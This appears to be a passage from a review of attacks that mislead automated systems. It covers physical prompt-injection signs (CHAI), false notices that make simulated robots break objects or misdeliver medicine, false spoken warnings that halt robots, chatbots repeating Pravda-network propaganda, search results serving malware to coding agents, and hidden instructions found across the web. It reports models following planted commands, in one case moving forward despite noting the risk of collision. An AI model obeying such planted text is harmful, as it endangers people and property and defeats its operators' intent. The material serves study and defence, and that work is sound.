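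In another simulation, two bicycles parked off the road stopped a car running Apollo from crossing an empty junction. All four approaches had stop signs, and the car was waiting for earlier arrivals to go first. It treated the bicycles as earlier arrivals because they were within 5 metres of the centre of a lane.

The researchers also tried the boxes scenario with a real car, using a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a lane marked out in a car park. For safety, a person drove while the car recorded its sensor data. When the researchers ran Autoware on the recording, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

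Perception worked correctly in these cases, but the planning rule led the car to stop where a careful human driver would have seen that there was room. Developers can change that rule. Wan and colleagues attribute one of the nine flaws to a probable programming error and the other eight to excessive caution. Those eight are harder to fix because a smaller margin also brings the car closer to real obstacles.

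### CHAI: signs written for machines

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on machines controlled by vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their paper, *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), presents the attack as a physical form of prompt injection.

The researchers tested four systems. The first was a drone that had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. The second was DriveLM, which drives by asking a model a series of questions about camera images. The third was CloudTrack, which helps a drone find a car that matches a description. The fourth was a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path. Each used either GPT-4o or InternVL2.5 8B, both from 2024.

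The team produced the signs in two stages. First, a language model proposed short phrases, then proposed more based on which ones had changed the target system's answer. Second, a search program tried combinations of phrase, lettering colour and, for most tasks, background colour, concentrating on the kinds that worked best. It scored each combination on several images so that the finished sign would also work from other viewpoints. The attacker needed to know the system's task and prompt and see its answers, but did not need access to its weights.

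The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on images that the team had not used to design the signs.

| System | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
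| Robotic car, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's rates were similar on the images used in the design: 72.8% for landing, 81.8% for DriveLM and 92.0% for CloudTrack. InternVL2.5 was less susceptible on the new images, and some of its wrong answers were not caused by the signs. In DriveLM, for example, its error rate was 33% without the sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points.

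The correct decision for the robotic car was to stop. In one example, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. The researchers scored the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera, so the car's percentages count wrong decisions rather than crashes. They also ran the landing task in a flight simulator with the drone moving, and a sign diverted it to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

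Some of the signs were closer to staged evidence than the paper's title suggests, because they were false statements rather than orders. In the flight simulator, the sign said the roof was safe. In the CloudTrack task, a label identified a civilian car as belonging to the police department whose car the drone was looking for. A system could read either one correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

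How much tuning a sign needed depended on the task. Candidate phrases in plain colours fooled GPT-4o 86.5% of the time in the CloudTrack task, almost as often as the finished sign, but only 25.5% of the time in the landing task. The choice of phrase and colours therefore mattered much more in the landing task.

Models also differ in how consistently they follow written commands. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested five models in control of a simulated robot that read labels on objects. Llama 3.3 70B followed all three kinds of injected command in every run. The much smaller Llama 3 8B never followed the plainest kind but always followed the other two.

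### False notices in a robot kitchen

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) compared false notices with bare commands. GPT-4o mini planned the actions of simulated kitchen robots that had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker wanted the robots to break a mug and an egg. The researchers added the attacker's text either to the task description or to a robot's list of observations, as if the robot had read a notice in the kitchen.

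In the "contextual deception" condition, the text contained a claim that the mug and egg were contaminated and a command to break them. When this text arrived as an observation, a robot working alone broke 7 of the 10 target objects over five runs, compared with 2 of 10 when the text contained only the command. Across both routes for delivering the text, the success rates were 65% with the contamination claim and 35% without it.

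A command written in the format of the robot's own actions worked as well as the contamination notice on both routes, so a false story was not the only way to improve on a bare command. The notice also combined a false fact with an order, and the researchers did not test the false fact alone. Given only the false fact that a mug was contaminated, a robot might wash it or leave it where it was.

In another condition, the attacker falsely reported that the fridge was leaking coolant and told the robot to put the food in the bin. The false report stopped the robot from putting anything in the fridge in all ten runs, but in nine of them the robot didn't carry out the attacker's instruction either.

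Robots that had received the contamination notice always went back to their assigned task after breaking the objects. In some runs they finished it, so a supervisor who checked only the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong. The notice was much less effective when the attacker wanted a sequence of four dependent actions. Its success rate fell from 70% to 15% when it was delivered through observations.

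In the tests with two robots, a single call to the model chose both robots' actions. The second robot broke something in all five runs when only the first had read the notice, but the first was never affected when only the second had read it. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, since the model chose the first robot's action before it reached the second robot's observations. The study used only one model and five runs for most conditions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

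A false notice can also divert a robot without causing any damage. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, describe a hospital robot that reads a false notice that its destination is closed and delivers medicine to another nurses' station. Every movement is safe, so a check for collisions or excessive speed would not catch the error. They tested several kinds of injected changes to a robot's mission on the planning models alone, without a robot or simulator. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, followed 18% to 20% of them, and the older Qwen2.5 7B followed 60% to 83%.

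### False warnings that keep a robot stopped

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, usually by flooding it with traffic. Wan and colleagues used the term "semantic denial of service" for their attacks with boxes and bicycles, which make a car stop because of how it interprets them. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) applied the idea to false spoken warnings.

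Each model received a generated picture of a household scene, a task such as fetching a bottle, and a transcript of what the robot's microphone had supposedly picked up. It then chose from 25 actions, including stopping. The attacker could add only a few words to the transcript. With a standard prompt that treated audio as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped InternVL3.5 38B in 45% of trials, GPT-5 Nano in 70%, Gemini 3 Flash in 71% and Qwen3-VL 32B in 84%.

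Most of these successes came from orders to stop, in English or Chinese, rather than from false facts. Across all models and prompts, including defensive ones, the strongest order worked in 33.9% of trials, while descriptions of hazards worked in only 1.7% to 10.9%. The most effective description was of an overheating motor, which the robot could not check with its camera. A report of liquid on the floor, which a camera could show, worked in 2.4% of trials. This resembles the Verification Boundary that Park and colleagues found in agents reading security write-ups. But a camera cannot show a gas leak either, and reports of one worked in only 3.8% of trials, so the robot's ability to check a claim explains only part of the difference.

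Combining different warnings was more effective than repeating one. The table shows how often the models stopped when Steinberg and Gal used six of the most effective phrases.

| Warnings in the transcript | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 38B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same one twice | 75.0% | 69.4% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
| Two different | 77.5% | 96.7% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
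| Three different | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

The models' written reasoning often combined the different warnings into a single emergency. Industrial safety standards also treat several independent alarms as stronger evidence than one, but the models mistakenly treated these warnings as independent, even though one loudspeaker can play any number of them.

An attacker can exploit a safety rule with a false warning because ignoring a real warning usually does far more harm than stopping for a false one. Suppose ignoring a real fire does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. The robot should then stop whenever the chance of a fire is above about 1%. The attacker only has to push the robot's estimate above that threshold, even if the robot still rates a fire as unlikely. A more cautious rule has a lower threshold, so a less convincing false warning is enough to trigger it.

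Dorzhiev found a similar effect with fabricated distance readings. A simulated robot halted in all 30 runs when seven of the eight directions around it appeared blocked, although the way ahead was clear. But an attacker who can insert such readings is already inside the robot's internal network and could send commands directly to its motors.

Removing much of Qwen3-VL's safety training did not solve the problem. Steinberg and Gal found that the modified model stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. They conclude that models' general tendency to follow instructions matters more than the final safety training, although they tested this on only one model.

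Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable reduced the stops to between 1.7% and 30%, depending on the model. But all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen3-VL also began acknowledging the false warnings instead of continuing its task. Counting these delays, the attack disrupted 98% of the model's trials, 31.5 percentage points more than without an attack. A genuine warning and a false one can use exactly the same words, so the robot needs other information, such as a motor temperature reading or a check on who is speaking.

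### From test rigs to deployed machines

Many of these experiments don't test whether a sensor would pick up the attacker's message. Steinberg and Gal typed the warnings into a transcript, and Nagaraja and colleagues wrote the notices directly into the robot's observations. In a real attack, a microphone would have to pick up the words over background noise, or a camera would have to read the notice from an angle. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound. *CHAI* comes closer to real conditions because the team printed its signs and photographed them under different lighting, but its small robotic car, which relies on one camera and one general-purpose model, is much simpler than a robotaxi.

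The poor performance of stickers on commercial cars is weak evidence of how staged scenes would perform. A sticker exploits the quirks of a particular vision model, so it often fails on a different one. A staged scene can use an ordinary object, such as a box, that different models perceive correctly, and planners with similar safety margins may react to it in the same way. Wan and colleagues found related flaws in Apollo and Autoware, although the two systems implement the rule differently.

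Extra sensors help against some scenes but not others. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can show that a projected pedestrian has no depth. But it would only confirm that the boxes beside the road are real, and in the car park test lidar was the sensor that detected the box and the bin. A detailed map could cast doubt on a stop sign where none had stood before, but it can't rule out a new obstacle or temporary roadworks.

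Remote operators could turn a permanent stop into a short delay. The half-hour stop in front of the boxes took place in a simulation where nobody could intervene. But operators do not always solve the problem quickly. Wan and colleagues cite a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones, without any sign of an attack. Two calls for remote help made matters worse, and a road crew had to come. If an attacker stopped many cars at once, operators would also have to divide their attention among them.

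Wan and colleagues could search only open-source planners for flaws, because robotaxi companies keep theirs private. The companies could run the same kind of search on their own software, and PlanFuzz is designed for developers with access to the code.

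## Audits of chatbots and search services in use

In an audit, researchers question a product as its users receive it and score the answers. Unlike in the experiments above, they plant nothing, using only falsehoods that others have already published. How often the product encounters a false page therefore depends on the real web.

Several audits concern the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes about 150 sites in dozens of languages in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network's administration to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit,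 estimated that the sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone visits the sites, and one of the main English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia and the user-written Community Notes on X often cite the network's articles as sources.

### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It used three prompts for each story: an "innocent" one asking neutrally whether the story was true, a "leading" one worded as if it were true, and a "malign" one meant to get the chatbot to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false story, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

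A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a test that produced a much lower figure (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 linked to a Pravda site.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
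| Chatbots | Ten, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Copilot and Grok | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 |
| Questions | 15 stories, each in an innocent, a leading and a malign version | 13 neutral questions: five adapted from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure details from Pravda stories |
| Answers per question and chatbot | One | Eight |
| What counts as repeating a falsehood | Asserting it, or repeating it with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
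| Answers repeating a falsehood | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |
| What the auditors disclosed | Scoring rules and examples, but not all the prompts or the results for each chatbot | All prompts and data |

The prompts probably explain part of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's were malign, and some included instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Answers to malign prompts show how well a chatbot resists misuse, not what it tells an ordinary reader. There were 150 malign prompts and 151 answers that repeated a falsehood, so the rate for ordinary users could be very different from the overall figure. But McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told the German broadcaster DW that innocent and leading prompts drew false answers too.

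Small changes in a question's wording may also affect whether chatbots cite Pravda sites. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that had never happened, in many cases citing Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

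NewsGuard's scoring was also stricter, though perhaps less so than its critics suggest. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard grouped claims the chatbot repeated with claims it flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation, but the objection does apply to weaker warnings, such as advice to treat a report with caution.

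According to the appendix, 30 answers linked to a Pravda site without supporting the claim. Ten of these said that reports conflicted, ten called the claim unverified, and ten connected the claim or the site with disinformation. A stricter scorer who counted the first two groups as repetition would have raised the rate from 5% to about 10%. Also counting cautious answers without a Pravda link could have raised it further.

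The two audits' results are much closer on links than on repetition. The chatbots therefore seem to have reached Pravda pages at broadly similar rates, and most of the gap in repetition must come from what the auditors asked, how each chatbot treated what it found, and how the auditors scored the result. NewsGuard could settle much of this by publishing the innocent-prompt scores of the four chatbots that both audits covered. It withheld results for individual chatbots, saying the problem was systemic. It also has a commercial interest in the question because it sells AI companies a data feed for blocking false claims.

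The lower figures also have a weakness, because a slightly different list of questions could have changed the number of Pravda links considerably. The 416 answers came from 52 pairings of a question with a chatbot, each repeated eight times, and all 34 links came from five of those pairings. Copilot produced 28 of the links, and for three questions it linked to a Pravda site in all eight answers.

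Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never linked to a Pravda site, so an auditor who counted only links would have rated it among the safest of the four. It was also the least consistent, giving conflicting verdicts on the same question in about 17% of comparisons, against 3% to 4% for the others. When an audit collects only one answer per prompt, as NewsGuard's does, chance can decide how such a chatbot scores on a particular story.

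### Later rounds

When NewsGuard repeated its tests, some chatbots had changed their sources without becoming more accurate. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that in May 2025 some no longer cited Pravda sites but repeated the same stories, citing other Russian propaganda outlets. The Decoder describes Copilot moving from Pravda sites to the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, after March 2025. The move was either later or less complete than The Decoder describes, since Alyukov and colleagues recorded Copilot's 28 links on 22 April.

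NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots collectively repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The ten claims tested came from the news in general, so the result doesn't show whether the Pravda network had become more or less effective.

In April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude, which had repeated the fewest falsehoods in NewsGuard's previous seven audits. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in response to 3 of 20 innocent and leading prompts, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In the earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4% of answers to similar prompts. NewsGuard calls this a sharp increase, but three failures in 20 prompts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

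In one of the three answers, Claude confirmed the claim that 450 Ukrainians were dying every month while crossing the Tisza river to avoid the draft. It cited a Pravda site that made this claim and an article by the Russian state outlet RT that did not. The RT citation was misleading because the article reported 45 deaths in all, which was correct when RT published it in June 2024.

The US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a larger test in July 2026. They asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. The test used no malign prompts, so it is a better guide to what ordinary users receive. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to begin with a correct reply or challenge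 the false premise, assess the evidence accurately and reach the right conclusion.

NPR also asked whether people would have done better with an ordinary search engine. For this comparison, a chatbot's answer failed only if nothing in it challenged the falsehood, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave helpful context and links.

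Auditors also have to decide how to count refusals. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't pass on a falsehood. If NewsGuard had counted refusals as failures in its March 2025 audit, the headline figure would have been 52% instead of 33%.

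### Grooming and data voids

The American Sunlight Project called the network's apparent strategy "LLM grooming", or publishing material so that language models will reproduce it. The term covers two routes. The articles can enter a model's training data and the model can learn their claims, which is a model-level attack, or a chatbot's search tool can find the articles when a user asks a question, which makes them staged evidence. NewsGuard's audit mainly documents the second route, through the links in the chatbots' answers, but its report also uses the first to explain the results.

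Alyukov and colleagues instead favour the explanation that chatbots cite Pravda sites when a question falls into a data void. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda links in answers to many kinds of questions, whereas data voids would produce them only for obscure ones. The 96 answers to the three questions about well-covered claims, such as whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, contained no Pravda links. Answers to the five questions about obscure details contained 20, and answers to the five questions adapted from NewsGuard contained 14.

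This is good evidence that the flood of articles had not displaced reliable sources on well-covered subjects. NewsGuard's own results support this. Sadeghi writes that when NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity and rejected Moscow's denials. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that found AI tools give inaccurate information more often where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

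The links are weaker evidence about training, because a model that had learned a false claim could repeat it without linking to anything. Of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, 17 contained no Pravda link. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots invented these answers, because several chatbots got the same questions wrong. But chatbots trained on the same articles would also get the same questions wrong, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

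A data void can also coincide with manipulation. Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. According to Sadeghi, the only person by that name previously found online was an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so the false reports had almost no competition. Several chatbots, including those of Meta and You.com, repeated the story as fact.

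Anyone who invents an event also creates a data void, as Luo and colleagues did when they invented a measurement for their agenda seeding attack. One story can therefore involve both manipulation, which is why the false page exists, and a data void, which is why a chatbot finds it.

Alyukov and colleagues accept that propagandists can create voids, but doubt that the Pravda network sets out to do so. They argue that a network with that goal would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. Yet a network this large may not need to target obscure subjects. NewsGuard counted 6.3 million articles in 2025, and some of them will match a narrow question that no reliable outlet has covered. Translation has a similar effect. Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda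 articles in languages where reliable online material is scarcer, such as Gaelic and Finnish.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. A chatbot company can block the network's sites, but in the May 2025 round, chatbots found the same stories elsewhere. Filling the void gives the chatbot something to compare the story with, but a fact-checker can do this only after the story has appeared.

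### What search services return to coding agents

Searches can also return false material other than propaganda. For example, an agent that writes software searches for error messages and packages, and a false result may lead it to install malware. Such agents usually search through an API, which lets one program request results from another.

AIR Research Lab published the WebSec Benchmark, a test of eight search APIs, on 23 November 2026. The lab is the research arm of AIR Security, a start-up that sells a firewall for AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*), so the company benefits if customers consider search results dangerous.

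*Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of eight search services. The researchers began with 8,684 recorded sessions in which open-source coding agents fixed real software problems, and kept the 850 with the most searching. They wrote plausible searches based on these sessions, without mentioning anything malicious in the searches. They sent 4,719 queries to the eight services and received more than 282,000 results. They fetched each page twice, once as an AI agent and once as an ordinary browser, to catch sites that show agents something different.

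The results contained malicious or risky material 1,026 times. In 534 searches, at least one result was already known to be malicious. If every query went to every service, those searches were about 1.4% of nearly 38,000, and the rates for individual services ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%. An agent that ran 20 unrelated searches at the average rate would have about a 25% chance of getting at least one such result. Searches within a real task resemble one another, so the bad results would probably be concentrated in fewer tasks than this estimate implies.

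Some of the attacks AIR found use staged evidence. In typosquatting, an attacker gives a package or documentation page a name that resembles a genuine one. In what AIR calls a "web hole" attack, an attacker re-registers an abandoned domain that still ranks well in search results and fills it with malicious content. An agent can read the content correctly and still be wrong about who published it. The 1,026 exposures also include pages with hidden instructions, so the total overstates the amount of staged evidence.

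In one case, the researchers found a page designed to rank first in searches about cryptocurrency projects. It was linked to a code repository called SolanaCry, whose download link no longer worked. They recovered the file from the Web Archive and connected it with known malware campaigns.

The benchmark measures exposure for coding queries only. It does not show how many agents would have opened the bad results, believed them or installed anything. AIR has not released its queries or its scanner, so nobody else can check what it classed as risky. The company also ranks the services on an index, where Firecrawl scored 21.59 and You.com 5.02. Those scores differ by a factor of more than four, while the highest exposure rate was less than three times the lowest.

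### Hidden instructions across the web

Researchers can count hidden instructions on a much larger scale because many follow recognisable patterns. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 release of the public archive Common Crawl. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news reports and other pages that only discussed such attacks.

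Researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two search engines for internet-connected machines yielded another 3,312. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code.

Many of these instructions were probably not attempts to deceive agents for profit. Site operators had placed 80.6% of those in the archive. Another 17.6% were in material supplied by third parties, such as job adverts, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. The most common template told a model to return random numbers. The researchers classified about 4,000 of the instructions as meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 as meant to identify AI bots and about 1,500 as meant to manipulate somebody's reputation.

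The team also tested whether the instructions worked, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received only a page's plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when they received a version that preserved the page's structure.

None of these figures measures staged evidence, because it doesn't contain the typical phrases that the search looks for. One template, found on 540 pages of a single site, made the doubtful claim that each page was the authoritative source on its subject and told the model to trust no other. The filter caught the order to the model, but would have missed the claim if it had appeared alone.

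Agents may also meet hostile pages more often than a low rate across the whole web suggests. About 0.4% of the results in the WebSec Benchmark were malicious or risky, hundreds of times the share of archived pages with injections. The two studies counted different things, so the ratio means little. But attackers have reason to build pages for the searches that agents run, and a random sample of the web gives those pages no extra weight.

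### Intent and the choice of sources

An audit records the answers a product gave its users on a particular day, and companies sometimes change those answers afterwards. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which Bing had failed, those queries stopped producing AI summaries, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. If an auditor asks the same questions again, the product may score better because the company fixed those answers, not because the product has become better at resisting new falsehoods.

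Researchers cannot tell from a chatbot's answers what a publisher intended. The main evidence that the Pravda network writes for machines is its huge output and tiny readership. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Such boasts are weak evidence because, as Alyukov and colleagues point out, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

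Audits cannot establish why a chatbot chose a source or whether the source changed its answer. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been little else to find on those stories, in which case Claude might have failed anyway. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to repeat the search with the suspect pages removed, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial product.

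Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, suggested to NewsGuard that journalists may have accidentally helped the network. Articles that expose Pravda sites often link to them, and search engines treat links as a sign of importance, so the coverage could have raised the sites' rankings. Checking whether this happened would require the companies' own search records.

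## Case reports of staged activity, forged documents and planted pages

Audits rarely show who published a false page or why. In four well-known cases of people misleading or stopping an automated system, those responsible explained what they had done, and some published videos or chat logs. The fifth case, a suspected betting fraud at a Paris airport, has to be reconstructed from sensor readings, betting records and official statements.

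### A traffic jam made of phones

At a May Day demonstration in Berlin, the artist Simon Weckert noticed that Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam around him, although there were no cars nearby. The app had apparently mistaken the slow-moving crowd's phones for vehicles. Weckert wondered whether phones alone would be enough to create a false traffic jam, and he describes what happened next in an Android Authority interview, *One year, 99 phones* (2020).

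Weckert loaded 99 Android phones into a red cart and pulled it through the streets of Berlin, including past Google's offices. Each phone had its own Google account and SIM card and was running navigation. Google Maps showed a traffic jam. He filmed the result and posted the video on YouTube.

Every phone in Weckert's cart really was on the street and moving at walking pace, and the software wrongly inferred a queue of slow cars. A filter for forged location data might have stopped the "ghost riders" that Franklin and colleagues cite, but it would not have flagged Weckert's phones.

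The cart was also a physical version of a Sybil attack, since one person appeared to be 99 drivers. Weckert could even have passed a test for separate machines, because he had 99 devices.

The project took more than a year to organise. No manufacturer or shop would take part, and Weckert couldn't afford to buy the phones, even second-hand. He borrowed some from friends for a day, along with their accounts and SIM cards, and hired the rest from companies that supply phones for conferences and testing. Others have since repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

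The evidence that it worked is Weckert's video, his own account and these repetitions. Google did not dispute the story, and replied that it loved to see creative uses of Maps, "whether via car or cart or camel". Weckert has kept the date secret to protect the borrowed accounts from possible retaliation, which also makes it harder to check the video against other traffic records. The only established effect is a wrong map, since the interview gives no evidence that any driver changed route.

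### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel released a video showing how to stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. California's Public Utilities Commission was about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could run their taxis in San Francisco around the clock. The activists objected that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and invited residents to join a "Week of Cone", as Taylor reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (2023).

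The group had discovered the method by chance. In *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes an activist who says several of them came across a stationary robotaxi with a cone on it. They didn't know whether the cone had stopped the car or somebody had put it there to mark that the car had already broken down. They tried it on other cars, and it worked.

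The activists suspected that the cone partly blocked the lidar on the roof. Cruise told Taylor that the protest had little effect on its fleet and that obstructing cars could cause congestion. Waymo had not replied when the article appeared.

Probably either the cone blocked part of the lidar's view or a camera correctly detected something on the bonnet. Neither would have given the car false information, so the case falls outside the strict definition of staged evidence. A cone placed in an open lane to suggest roadworks would meet that definition.

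The cones exploit a machine's rule of stopping when in doubt, as did the boxes in Wan and colleagues' experiments and the false spoken warnings given to robots. Several commenters on Schneier's post argued that the cars had behaved as intended, since driving off with a loose object on the bonnet would be dangerous. A human driver would stop too but could then get out and remove the cone, while an empty car has to wait for somebody to come.

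Videos and Cruise's comments make it fairly certain that cones stopped some cars, but nobody published how many were stopped or for how long. Official tallies of robotaxi trouble don't help, because the cars often caused trouble without any protesters involved. Taylor cites San Francisco's fire chief, whose department had logged 66 incidents with driverless cars since May 2022, including cars that drove over fire hoses and blocked fire engines.

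### Hot evenings at Charles de Gaulle

On Polymarket, people bet on real-world events, including the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. Until April 2026, Polymarket settled the Paris bets using an automated weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the French forecasting agency Météo-France. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the recorded temperature jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, each time setting the day's high.

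The second jump was stranger. The temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, and then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so the drop is consistent with a heat source close to the instrument, but it doesn't show what the source was.

A user called "xX25Xx" staked $119 on the temperature going above about 18°C on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). That payout implies market odds of about 1 in 180. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the stake was 20 times the user's typical wager and that no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike. The user later deleted the account.

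The total winnings are less certain. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) reports about $34,000 in total over the two evenings. Euronews (2026) reports almost €30,000, roughly the same amount, but attributes all of it to a bet on 6 April. It also dates the second spike to 19 April, the day Polymarket switched to a station at another airport, Le Bourget. Bets on the contracts for the two days totalled about $1.4 million.

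Many of the headlines mention a hair dryer, but Euronews calls that story an unverified rumour. People on weather and betting forums suggested that somebody had warmed the sensor with a battery-powered hair dryer or a lighter. The sensor was accessible because it stood by a public road, according to Engadget.

Météo-France's own statements are more limited but carry more weight. Its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. It based the complaint partly on "physical findings on one of our instruments", without saying what these were. The suggestion of a betting scam came from a French weather association, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

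The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May 2026, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement by the French gambling regulator, ANJ. More than two months later, the regulator wrote only that some bets appeared to be rigged and that somebody may have hacked the sensors. It named no suspect and reported no finding about how the temperature rose. It also noted that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users, which may make it harder to find out who placed the bets.

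The regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in France on 16 July, on the ground that the site promoted unlicensed gambling. It mentioned the weather bets as an example of the wider problem. Polymarket announced on 21 August that it was challenging the block in court, as 24matins reports in *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026). That case concerns the block, so a ruling need not establish who, if anyone, heated the sensor.

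A settlement rule paid out the bets, with no AI involved. If somebody did heat the sensor, the thermometer correctly measured the air around it, and the rule applied the reading as written. The error was treating the air temperature beside one instrument as the temperature of Paris. An AI agent settling the bets from the same single reading could have made the same mistake, however well it reasoned.

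People who could see more than one reading did notice. One was Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport. This insurance pays out when an instrument records specified conditions, without proof of a loss, so a heated sensor could in principle trigger insurance payments as well as bets. Hallali also warned that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the station for take-offs and landings, though Insurance Journal reports no effect on any flight.

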